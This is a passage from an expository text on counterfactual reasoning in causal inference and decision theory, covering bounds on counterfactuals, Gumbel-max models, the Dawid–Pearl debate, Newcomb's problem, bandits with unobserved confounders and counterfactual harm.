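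*The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2000) points out that data can sometimes show that monotonicity is false. If one treatment is at least as good as the other for every patient, no way of assigning treatments can produce more recoveries than giving everyone the better one, or fewer than giving everyone the worse one. The overall recovery rate in the records must therefore lie between the two rates from the trial. In the model with the resistant patients, about 44 per cent of all patients survive under the physicians' choices, compared with 25 per cent if everyone takes the drug and 40 per cent if nobody does. The rate under the physicians' choices is outside the range that monotonicity allows, so the drug must help some patients and harm others.

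Passing the test doesn't establish monotonicity, since the rival clinic passes it too. An analyst who reports 0.2 for the clinic patient is relying on knowledge of how the treatments work, such as a biological reason why treatment 0 would help everyone whom treatment 1 helps. Without that knowledge, the analyst should report the whole range.

### Sequences of decisions

Long courses of treatment involve many decisions, and the patient's condition can take more than two values. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) wanted to use a patient's recorded history to compute how the patient would have fared under a different policy. They start from a model that gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, they don't determine the counterfactual.

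Suppose a patient could move to any of four states. The action taken gives these states probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative action would give them 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One simple mechanism divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a segment for each state, with lengths equal to the probabilities, and picks a random point. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, a patient who moved to state 2 would certainly have moved to state 3 under the alternative action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the patient would certainly have moved to state 4. Both orders give the same probabilities for each action, so no data on states and actions can settle which order is correct.

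The first of these answers is odd, because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability. If the patient actually moved to state i, the alternative can lead to another state j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, this leaves only states 2 and 4. With only two outcomes and two actions, the condition implies monotonicity.

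The Gumbel-max model is one mechanism that satisfies the condition. For each possible next state j, it draws a background variable g_j = −log(−log u_j), where u_j is uniform between 0 and 1. The next state is the one with the highest value of log p_j + g_j. To compute a counterfactual, the program first draws values of g that would have led to the state the patient actually reached (abduction). It keeps those values and replaces each p_j with the probability of state j under the alternative action (action), then finds the new highest value (prediction). In the example, the patient would have stayed in state 2 with probability 0.77 and moved to state 4 with probability 0.23.

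The figure of 0.77 comes from the choice of mechanism. For this pair of actions, other mechanisms that also satisfy counterfactual stability give a probability of 1 or 0 that the patient stays in state 2. Gumbel-max models are convenient because they work with any set of probabilities and are easy to sample from, but neither property is evidence that a disease works this way.

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated patients had four vital signs and could receive three treatments. Discharge earned a reward of +1 and death −1. One in five patients had diabetes, which made their glucose levels fluctuate more. The simulated physicians knew all of this and followed a good policy, with occasional random deviations. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a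 new policy from the remaining data.

Two standard methods of evaluating the new policy from the records rated it above the physicians' policy, but it did much worse when the researchers ran it in the simulator. The average over the Gumbel-max counterfactuals also overrated the new policy, but the individual histories helped to explain the error. In about 10 per cent of cases, a patient had died and the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. The full chart of one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The learned model predicted a quick discharge because it had no information about glucose. The counterfactuals were useful for choosing which charts to read, but the researchers needed the glucose readings in the chart to find the mistake.

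The average had to come out equally wrong. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the counterfactual rewards over all recorded histories gives the new policy's expected reward under the learned model, whichever compatible mechanism we choose. In the original clinic, all of the 30 per cent who recovered would also have recovered on treatment 0, as would a fifth of the 50 per cent who did not, so the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. In the rival clinic it is 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because the mechanism affects only which patients benefit.

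An analyst who doesn't want to assume one mechanism can compute bounds over all of them. Suppose that in a single step the patient reached state i, which had probability p_i, and that the alternative action gives state j probability p′_j. The probability that the patient would have reached j under the alternative action is at least max(0, p_i + p′_j − 1) / p_i and at most min(p_i, p′_j) / p_i. In the four-state example, these bounds exclude state 1 but allow any probability from 0 to 1 for each of the other states. The bounds are tighter when one outcome is very likely. If the observed state had probability 0.9 and the alternative action also gives it 0.9, the probability that the patient would still have reached it is at least 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

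Bounds tend to become less informative over a sequence. If a patient must get through two steps, the probability of getting through each is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the background variables of the steps are independent, then the probability of getting through both is between 0.04 and 0.64. The upper bound is four times the lower one after one step and sixteen times after two.

### Dawid's objection to counterfactuals in decisions

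Some statisticians conclude that decision-makers should do without counterfactuals altogether. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argues that they are unnecessary for predicting the effects of actions and may mislead. His argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can observe what would have happened under an action not taken, so nobody can check assumptions about it.
2. Conclusions about counterfactuals can depend on those assumptions.
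3. If no observation can distinguish two models, we should draw the same inferences from both. Dawid calls this Jeffreys's Law.
4. To choose an action, a decision-maker needs only the probabilities of the outcomes under each available action.

A counterfactual question about the patient who did not recover has the answer 0.2 in one clinic and 0.8 in the other, and no data on treatment and recovery can settle which is right. A doctor choosing a treatment for a new patient doesn't need to know, because in both clinics the recovery rate is 0.4 under treatment 0 and 0.3 under treatment 1, so treatment 0 is the better choice.

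Dawid limits his argument to predicting the effects of actions. He accepts that counterfactuals matter for questions about what caused a past outcome, such as whether an aspirin cured a headache. He adds that clear answers to such questions usually require an essentially deterministic theory, like one in which age completely determines recovery.

Pearl disputes the first premise. He is right that data can contradict some counterfactual assumptions, as the model with the resistant patients shows, but surviving such a test doesn't verify an assumption. Technology offers a further exception. For example, a lender could show a human reviewer a real application while sending an edited copy to its scoring program, and so observe how one applicant fares when two mechanisms receive different inputs. Park and Lee study decisions that include such actions. They require the analyst to state which of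 these actions an experimenter can carry out, since many mathematically well-defined counterfactuals are impossible to produce.

Pearl also argues that an error in a counterfactual conclusion does no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and that if it does have consequences, we can test it by seeing how decisions based on it turn out. But some decisions don't provide such a test. Suppose a court awards compensation because it finds that a patient would have survived on another drug. The award matters a great deal to both sides, but nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the finding was correct.

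Pearl's better reply concerns decisions that recur. He interprets "the aspirin cured my headache" as a prediction about the next headache, which researchers can test by following the same people over time. The clinic treats a chronic disease, so it could give treatment 0 in a later episode to patients who had not recovered on treatment 1. If each patient's relevant characteristics stay the same and the first treatment has no lasting effect, 20 per cent of these patients would recover in the original clinic and 80 per cent in the rival. But if whatever determines recovery changed completely between episodes, 40 per cent would recover in both clinics, and researchers would learn nothing about the first episode. Pearl says that researchers can in principle test whether people's characteristics are stable.

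Dawid could accept this experiment without giving up his position, because how likely patients with a particular medical history are to recover under treatment 0 is an ordinary question about the effect of an action. Pearl thinks counterfactual language is still the best way to arrive at such questions, and compares banning it to banning division for fear of dividing by zero.

He also objects to any rule that would keep untestable quantities out of the intermediate steps of an analysis. In trials where some patients ignore their assigned treatment, researchers can calculate bounds on the treatment's average effect, and Dawid accepts these bounds as sound. Researchers derive them from models in which each patient has a fixed response, such as always doing as told or always doing the opposite. Dawid objects to these patient types as untestable, but they lead to a result that an experiment could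 check. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as tools, but it does not justify acting on a number such as 0.2 when 0.8 fits the data equally well.

The fourth premise holds whenever the reward depends only on the actual outcome. It fails for a decision-maker who also cares about harm, meaning leaving a patient worse off than the other treatment would have. Giving everyone treatment 0 harms nobody in the original clinic, but in the rival clinic it harms the 30 per cent of patients who would have recovered on treatment 1.

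## Which expected value should guide a choice

Dawid holds that a decision-maker needs only the probabilities of the outcomes under each available action. But "under an action" can mean several things. If Y is the reward, an agent considering action a could maximise any of these:

- E[Y | a], the average reward in situations where the agent takes a;
- E[Y | do(a)], the average reward when an intervention sets the action to a;
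- E[Y_a | a′], the average reward that a would bring in situations where the agent was about to take a′.

In an SCM, all three are averages of the potential response Y_a(u) over the settings u of the background variables. They differ only in the weights:

E[Y | a] = Σ_u P(u | a) Y_a(u)

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_u P(u) Y_a(u)

E[Y_a | a′] = Σ_u P(u | a′) Y_a(u).

Which expected value to use therefore depends on what the agent should believe about the background variables when evaluating an action. In the clinic from the earlier sections, where physicians choose treatments by age, the three expected values lead to different choices.

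| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| among patients who received the treatment | 0 | 0.375 |
| if everyone receives the treatment | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| among patients whose physicians intend treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| among patients whose physicians intend treatment 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row favours treatment 1 and the second favours treatment 0. The last two rows favour treatment 0 when the physicians intend treatment 1, and are neutral when they intend treatment 0.

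### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, ranks actions by E[Y | a]. Under this theory, the best action is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early version of the causal theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They weight each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I did a, this outcome would follow". In an SCM that conditional is Y_a = y, so their expected utility is E[Y | do(a)]. David Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on its actions. The agent weights each hypothesis by its probability, without conditioning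 on the action. A setting u, together with the equations, is such an account, so Lewis's formula becomes Σ_u P(u) Y_a(u), which is also E[Y | do(a)].

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour found less conflict between the theories than most philosophers do. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), they point out that causal decision theorists also condition on an event, the intervention that sets the action. On this view, both sides can use the same rule and differ only in whether they regard the choice as an intervention or as an event with its usual causes. Pearl similarly distinguishes an act, which an observer sees from outside and which is evidence about its causes, from an action, which an agent is still considering. He thinks that agents should deliberate about actions. Otherwise, in an example he takes from Brian Skyrms, patients should avoid the doctor because people who visit doctors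 are more likely to be ill.

### Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory looks foolish in that example. Its recommendation is harder to dismiss in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces a transparent box, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether the agent takes one box or both.

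Conditioning on the choice gives

E[Y | one box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

E[Y | both boxes] = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends one box. It would do so for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

In the causal graph, the agent's earlier state of mind affects both the prediction and the choice, and no arrow runs from the choice to the prediction. Intervening on the choice leaves the contents of the boxes alone. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, then

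E[Y | do(one box)] = 1,000,000q

E[Y | do(both boxes)] = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever q is, and causal decision theory recommends it.

The two sides agree on what an experiment would show, so running one wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes and a coin flip then determines what each participant takes. Participants who take both boxes would average $1,000 more than those who take one. If participants choose for themselves, those who take one box would average $979,000 more. The two sides disagree about which comparison matters to someone who is still deciding.

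The best argument for taking both boxes is that the money is either already in the opaque box or not. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both whether it was full or empty. The agent knows this in advance, so it has little reason to wait for the advice.

The best argument for taking one box is that agents who do so get rich. Followers of causal decision theory usually find the opaque box empty, and they can foresee this. Lewis replied in *"Why Ain'cha Rich?"* (1981) that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty gets $1,000, and would have got nothing by taking only the opaque box.

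Lewis's reply works for a choice between boxes that the predictor has already filled, but it is a weaker guide to what kind of agent to become or build. Intervening on the agent's disposition before the prediction also changes the prediction, so even under causal decision theory, a disposition to take one box has the higher expected value, 990,000 against 11,000. Followers of the theory would pay to commit in advance to taking one box, even though they would consider that choice a mistake once the boxes were full.

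What causal decision theory recommends also depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Christopher Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision* (2016), extends Meek and Glymour's approach to cases that include crystal balls and time travellers. If a predictor sees the actual choice in a crystal ball, we can draw an arrow from the choice to the prediction. Setting the choice then changes the contents of the opaque box, so causal decision theory also recommends taking only that box.

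### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

A medical case with the same structure favours the causal side. Suppose a lesion makes people likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking is harmless. In an invented example, half the population has the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 90 per cent smoke and 50 per cent get cancer. Of those without it, 10 per cent smoke and none get cancer. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 100.

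Smokers have a 45 per cent risk of cancer and non-smokers a 5 per cent risk, so

E[Y | smoke] = 1 − 45 = −44

E[Y | abstain] = −5.

An intervention on smoking leaves everyone with the average risk of 25 per cent:

E[Y | do(smoke)] = 1 − 25 = −24

E[Y | do(abstain)] = −25.

Evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a lesion that the choice does not affect. Few people find this advice convincing.

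Defenders of the evidential theory answer with the tickle defence. The lesion must affect the choice through something, such as a craving, and the agent can notice the craving before choosing. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with the lesion feel the craving, compared with 10 per cent of those without, and that the lesion influences smoking in no other way. An agent who feels the craving has a 45 per cent risk of cancer. Smoking provides no further evidence of the lesion, so the expected value is −44 for smoking and −45 for abstaining. Without the craving, the values are −4 and −5. The agent should smoke in both cases, as causal decision theory recommends.

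Conditioning on the craving satisfies the back-door criterion because it blocks the path from smoking through the lesion to cancer. Ellery Eells developed the defence in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), arguing that such common causes influence a rational agent's choice through its beliefs and desires, which the agent can know.

The defence requires a good deal of self-knowledge, but people are often wrong about why they want things. It also requires positivity, which fails if everyone with the craving smokes.

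The defence also does not help those who want to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the agent's knowledge of its own state means that its choice gives no further evidence about the prediction, evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. If the predictor simulates the whole deliberation, including its last step, no feeling the agent notices beforehand contains everything the predictor used, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it still give different answers.

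### Intervening on the output of a decision procedure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure that other systems may also be running. The agent intervenes on that output rather than on the physical action.

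For Newcomb's problem, we add a point F to the graph, representing the output of the agent's decision procedure for this problem. An arrow runs from F to the action, and another runs from F to the prediction because the predictor works out what the same procedure would produce. If the predictor's model matches the procedure 99 per cent of the time, setting F to "one box" gives an expected value of 990,000 and setting it to "both boxes" gives 11,000. In the smoking case, no arrow runs from F to the lesion, so setting F to "smoke" gives −24 and setting it to "abstain" gives −25.

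| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, without the tickle defence | one box | abstain |
| Causal | both boxes | smoke |
| Functional | one box | smoke |

Many people find this pair of answers attractive, but there is no agreed account of what an intervention on F means. A deterministic procedure mathematically has exactly one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it produced a different one is like asking what would happen if 7 + 5 were 13.

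Once someone draws the graph, the do-operator gives a definite answer, but the theory doesn't determine which arrows should leave F. It is unclear, for example, whether a different output would also change the output of a slightly different program, or the choice of a person who reasons similarly. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general theory of such dependencies.

William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), gives a case that falls between the two problems. A trait like the lesion makes people likely to take one box, and a predictor fills the opaque box after looking only at that trait. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take one box if the predictor is representing the agent's procedure, but both boxes if the trait is merely a symptom. The theory's advice therefore depends on how we describe physical facts that barely differ.

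Experiments cannot establish the missing arrows, because nobody can set the output of a fixed mathematical function. A designer can install different programs and observe how predictors treat them, which is an ordinary intervention and gives good evidence about which program to build. But it doesn't show that a program should reason as if its own output could vary once the boxes are already full or empty.

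### The greedy casino

An agent can also compare actions by E[Y_a | a′], which treats its inclination a′ as evidence but not its final action a. This is compatible with causal decision theory, because an inclination the agent notices before acting is part of what it knows. In the smoking case, smoking has the higher expected value whichever way the agent is inclined. Conditioning on the inclination is more useful when the best action depends on it.

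*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a casino that exploits its customers' habits. The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time, independently of who is drunk. These two facts determine which machine a gambler is inclined to play, although the gamblers don't know this. The machines detect both facts and adjust their chances of paying out.

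| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| sober | blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| drunk | off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| drunk | blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four rows are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 15 per cent of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent, which inspectors test by sending randomly chosen gamblers to randomly chosen machines. In this test each machine pays out 30 per cent of the time, so the casino passes.

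Neither figure helps a gambler choose, because the two machines pay the same in the records (0.15) and the same in the trial (0.30). But among gamblers inclined to play M1, in the first and last rows, M1 pays 0.15 and M2 pays 0.45, and the figures are reversed among those inclined to play M2. A gambler who always plays the machine they are not inclined to play therefore wins 45 per cent of the time.

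The rule behind this policy is that an agent inclined towards a′ should choose the action a with the highest E[Y_a | a′]. The three researchers called it the regret decision criterion in 2015, and Bareinboim and colleagues call it the counterfactual decision criterion in their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning.

When there are two actions, the agent can calculate this quantity from records and an ordinary trial. If everyone played M2, half of them would be people already inclined to play it, who win 15 per cent of the time. The trial's average for M2 must then satisfy

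0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y_M2 | M1],

which gives 0.45. With three machines, the average for M2 would combine two unknown rates, one for people inclined to play M1 and one for people inclined to play M3. The agent would need a different experiment or further assumptions.

### Randomising within each intention

The experimenter stops each gambler who is about to play, records the intended machine, has the gambler play a randomly chosen machine, and records whether the gambler wins. Averaging the results separately for each combination of intended and actual machine gives every E[Y_a | a′]. An ordinary trial also assigns machines at random but doesn't record intentions.

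This works because a gambler's intention exists before the action, while both machines are still options. The earlier question about the clinic patient who did not recover also conditions on the outcome, which is known only after the patient has taken treatment 1.

People change their minds, so the experimenter has to decide which intention to record. Bareinboim and his co-authors use the last one, which is for the machine the gambler would have played if not interrupted. The interruption must not change this intention. The casino must also keep its payout rules, because the old averages would be useless if the machines responded to gamblers' new habits. A similar difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees that the agent will override its first inclination, because the final action then provides evidence about the boxes' contents that the inclination does not.

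Bareinboim and colleagues tested the rule in simulations in 2015. The casino is a bandit problem, the standard model of an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, and the researchers used a common method called Thompson sampling. The method keeps a probability distribution for each option's payout rate, draws a rate from each distribution, and plays the option with the highest draw. They compared three versions:

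- the standard version, which ignores intentions;
- a version that learns separate payout rates for each intention;
- a causal version that also starts with the casino's records and gives extra weight to the machine that looks better so far.

Consistency makes E[Y_a | a] equal to the observed rate E[Y | a], so the causal version can use the records to estimate how well people do when they follow their inclinations. It then only has to estimate how well they do when they go against them.

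The researchers averaged regret, the total shortfall compared with always playing the best machine, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each. In a second casino, M1 has the higher win rate in the records (0.40 to 0.15), but M2 has the higher win rate in a trial (0.375 to 0.35). The best policy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 45 per cent of the time.

| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret, greedy casino | Regret, second casino |
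|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Separate rates for each intention | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In the greedy casino, a wrong choice reduces the expected reward by 0.30 on average. The standard version's regret therefore corresponds to about 500 wrong choices in 1,000 plays, which is no better than tossing a coin. The second version made about 37 wrong choices, and the causal version about three. More plays would not have helped the standard version, because the two rates it compared are both 0.30.

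### Why using the intention cannot lower the best reward

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy using the intended action is never worse than the best policy ignoring it. For a single decision, the reason fits in one line:

max_a Σ_a′ P(a′) E[Y_a | a′] ≤ Σ_a′ P(a′) max_a E[Y_a | a′].

The left side is the best reward when everybody takes the same action. The right side lets the agent choose a different action for each intention. An agent can always ignore the intention, so knowing it cannot lower the best available reward. In the casino, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.45.

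The two sides are equal when no confounder links the intended action to the outcome, because the intention then carries no relevant information. They can also be equal when there is a confounder, as in the clinic, where treatment 0 is at least as good whichever treatment the physicians intend, so both sides are 0.4. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, proves that the two kinds of policy have the same optimum under certain graphical conditions.

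The theorem compares the best policies but doesn't account for the learning needed to find them. An agent that uses intentions has to learn an average for every pair of intended and actual actions, so with K actions it learns K² averages instead of K. The extra learning may not be worthwhile in a short experiment, but over a long run it is if the intention matters. For one algorithm of this kind, Bareinboim and his co-authors prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than K√(T log T), up to a constant. In the greedy casino, an agent that ignores intentions falls behind by at least 0.15 per round for as long as it plays.

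The result extends to sequences of decisions. Bareinboim and his co-authors describe a shop where a manager decides whether to restock, and unrecorded factors affect both the manager's decisions and the shop's reward. In their model, the expected reward at each step is 0.9 if an automated system does the opposite of what the manager intends and 0.1 if it follows the manager's intention. The best policy is always to do the opposite, which gives a higher expected reward than any policy based only on the stock.

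An automated system that fully replaces the manager loses the information in the manager's intentions, even though the manager's own decisions were bad. But keeping the manager involved takes time, so Bareinboim and his co-authors give an algorithm for finding the best policy when the system can consult the manager only a limited number of times.

### Is this an ordinary bandit with an extra observation?

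One objection is that none of this requires counterfactuals. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a customer's age. If we record the agent's intention as a variable Z before it acts, then E[Y_a | a′] equals E[Y | do(a), Z = a′], which an ordinary contextual bandit method can learn.

Bareinboim and colleagues reply that an intention differs from a customer's age, which is the same whoever chooses the action. An ordinary intervention replaces the process that produces the agent's natural choice, so the intention appears in the data only if someone arranges to intercept it. The 2015 paper adds that not every recorded variable is a suitable context, and that deciding which ones are requires causal knowledge.

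These replies explain why people might overlook the intention, but they don't show that an agent needs a new method once it has the intention. One of the algorithms in the 2026 introduction runs a separate copy of a standard bandit method for each intended action. The simulations also support the objection. In the greedy casino, a contextual bandit that learned separate rates for each intention reduced regret from 150.47 to 11.03, which is 93 per cent of the improvement that the causal version achieved. In the second casino, it achieved 89 per cent of that version's improvement.

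The rest of the improvement came from using the old records and from the extra weighting, and the simulations don't separate the two effects. Using the records takes causal reasoning that a standard contextual method would not do by itself. The records have no column for intention, but when people act freely, the action they take is also the one they intended. Consistency therefore lets the agent use these records, but only for cases where intention and action match.

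The casino example is consistent with the idea that agents should maximise expected reward under interventions, but it shows that an agent should first condition on everything relevant it knows, which can include its own inclination. E[Y_a | a′] is the effect of an intervention within a group with the same intention, and an experiment can measure it if the intention is recorded.

### Deciding which variables to leave alone

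Like an agent's inclinations, the value that any variable takes naturally can carry information about hidden causes. Fixing the value destroys that information. In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim study agents that can intervene on any set of variables in a known causal graph, or on none.

In one model, U is an unobserved fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1. The variable Z equals 1 − U, X copies Z, and the reward Y is 1 if X and U differ and 0 otherwise. If the agent doesn't intervene, X always differs from U and the reward is always 1. If the agent sets X to either value, X equals U half the time and the average reward falls to 0.5. The agent therefore does best by not setting X, even though X is the only observed variable that directly affects the reward.

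An agent that always sets every variable it can may therefore never find the best policy, however long it experiments. Trying every possible intervention avoids this problem but can take a long time. Lee and Bareinboim use the graph to narrow the search in two steps:

1. They remove redundant interventions. If Z affects the reward only through X, then setting Z as well as X changes nothing.
2. They remove sets of variables that cannot be uniquely best in any model with that graph.

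If no hidden cause links the reward to any variable upstream of it, the only set that remains is the set of all the reward's direct causes. If such a hidden cause exists, several sets may remain, and the agent has to try them.

Park and Lee extend the method to graphs that are only partly known, and in one of their simulations it reduced 19,683 possible interventions to 54. But fewer options do not guarantee faster learning. In another of their tasks, one of the two learning methods they tried incurred slightly more regret with a partly reduced list than with the full one.

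The list of useful interventions also depends on what the agent can control. Suppose that X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects the reward, and a hidden cause links X₁ to the reward. An agent that can set both variables needs to consider only setting X₂ or doing nothing, but if it cannot set X₂, setting X₁ becomes worth trying. In Park and Lee's numerical example, the average reward is 0.4375 for doing nothing, 0.525 for setting X₁ to its best value and 0.55 for setting X₂ to its best value. If the agent cannot set X₂ and simply removes that option from the original list, it is left with doing nothing, which has the lowest average reward of the three.

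### Sending different values to different parts of a system

An ordinary intervention on X sends the same value of X to every mechanism that X affects. Sometimes an experimenter can instead send different values to different mechanisms, as in the earlier example of the lender with the edited application. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes an audit of an automated system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. The auditors suspect that the system penalises some car colours. Colour might also affect speed, for example because other drivers react to a red car. The auditors therefore edit the colour in the footage, which changes the system's input but not how anyone drove.

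Raghavan and Bareinboim call a counterfactual distribution realizable if an agent can draw samples from it through physical actions. Realizability differs from identifiability, which is whether the agent can calculate a quantity from other data. Their main constraint is that each unit can go through each mechanism only once.

When an experimenter can alter the input to each mechanism separately, a counterfactual is realizable exactly when none of the mechanisms needed to produce its values would have to run twice with different inputs. The machine a gambler intended to play and the result of playing another machine can be observed together, because the gambler plays only once. A patient's outcomes on both treatments cannot, because the patient would have to respond twice. The counterfactual about the patient who did not recover is unrealizable for the same reason.

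*Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2026) adds realizable counterfactuals to the actions an agent can choose. In the paper's example, a hospital patient reports symptoms, a physician and an AI tool each assess the report, and both assessments affect the treatment outcome. An interface could send one version of the report to the physician and another to the tool. The hospital could then learn which pair of versions leads to the best outcomes.

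This would not work in the same way if the physician looked at the tool's score before assessing the patient. The physician's response to the first version would require the tool's score for that version, and the action also requires its score for the second, so the tool would have to score the same patient twice with different inputs.

The best action of this kind is never worse than the best ordinary intervention, because the agent can always send the same value everywhere. A numerical example in Park and Lee's revised version of this work shows how much such an action can help. In the example, a variable W affects the reward both directly and through Z and then X, and a hidden cause links Z to the reward. The average reward is 0.2246 if the agent does nothing, 0.2368 if it sets W to 0, and 0.8848 if it sends 0 directly to the reward mechanism and 1 to Z.

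Most of that gain doesn't depend on splitting W. By the same equations, an agent that sets W to 0 and X to 1, an ordinary intervention on two variables, earns 0.82. Splitting W adds about 0.065 because Z and X can still vary with the hidden cause, and when that cause is present, X usually takes the value that suits it. This advantage disappears if no hidden cause links the reward to the variables upstream of it. Park and Lee prove that setting the reward's direct causes is then as good as any counterfactual action.

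## Objectives that count the outcomes of actions not taken

An agent that maximises expected reward scores each action by the outcome it leads to. People often also care about what would have happened had they acted differently. A doctor may feel worse about losing a patient who would have lived untreated than about losing one who would have died anyway, and a judge may regret jailing someone who would have committed no crime if released. Potential outcomes make it easy to write such concerns into an objective, but it is harder to learn from data which decision serves that objective best.

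### Losses and regret

Statisticians usually work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and call a policy's expected loss its risk. A standard loss ℓ(d; Y(d)) depends on the decision d and its outcome, while a counterfactual loss ℓ(d; Y(0), …, Y(K−1)) depends on d and the potential outcomes under all K available decisions.

The oldest case is regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage defined as the gap between the best outcome the unit could have had and the one it got, max_k Y(k) − Y(d). Its expected value is

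E[max_k Y(k)] − E[Y(d)].

The first term does not depend on the decision, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising the expected outcome. Regret changes the choice only if it enters the loss in some other way, for example if large regrets count more than proportionally.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) use regret of that kind to explain the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so no utility that depends only on the money received fits both choices. A formula that David Bell proposed in 1982 fits both by adding a term for the difference between the two lotteries' results. In that term, missing out on a sum lowers utility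 more than coming out ahead by the same sum raises it. The formula describes people's choices without showing whether those choices are good.

### Two drugs with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that half of untreated patients survive. Drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, so its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Drug B cures 80 per cent and kills the remaining 20 per cent, so its survival rate is also 0.8. The two drugs divide the patients differently among the four types of unit.

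| Type | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Never survivor | 20% | 10% |
| Responder | 30% | 40% |
| Harmed | 0% | 10% |
| Always survivor | 50% | 40% |

A standard loss that depends only on survival ranks the drugs equally. Richens and his co-authors say that doctors systematically prefer drug A, because 10 per cent of the patients given drug B die from it and would have lived without it.

That 10 per cent assumes that drug B is just as likely to kill patients who would have lived untreated as those who would have died. If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, it would harm nobody, and if it killed only patients who would have lived, it would harm 20 per cent of all patients. A trial of either drug against no treatment would show 80 per cent survival with the drug and 50 per cent without it, and these results are consistent with any harmed share from 0 to 20 per cent. So doctors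 who prefer drug A are relying on knowledge of how the drugs work.

### Putting harm into the objective

Richens and his co-authors start from the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, on which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If the agent took a and the outcome was y, the harm is

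h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where U is the utility of the person affected. The probability comes from abduction, action and prediction in an SCM. The maximum ensures that only cases in which the default would have been better count. In the example, let survival have utility 1 and death 0. A patient who died on drug B had an even chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5. For a patient who died on drug A it is 0. Averaged over all patients, the expected harm is 0.1 for drug B and 0 for drug A.

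Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and the two quantities split the ordinary effect of an action:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = expected benefit − expected harm.

Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 − 0 for drug A and 0.4 − 0.1 for drug B, so the two drugs are equal on this measure. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm and maximise U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's aversion to it. With λ = 1, drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.7.

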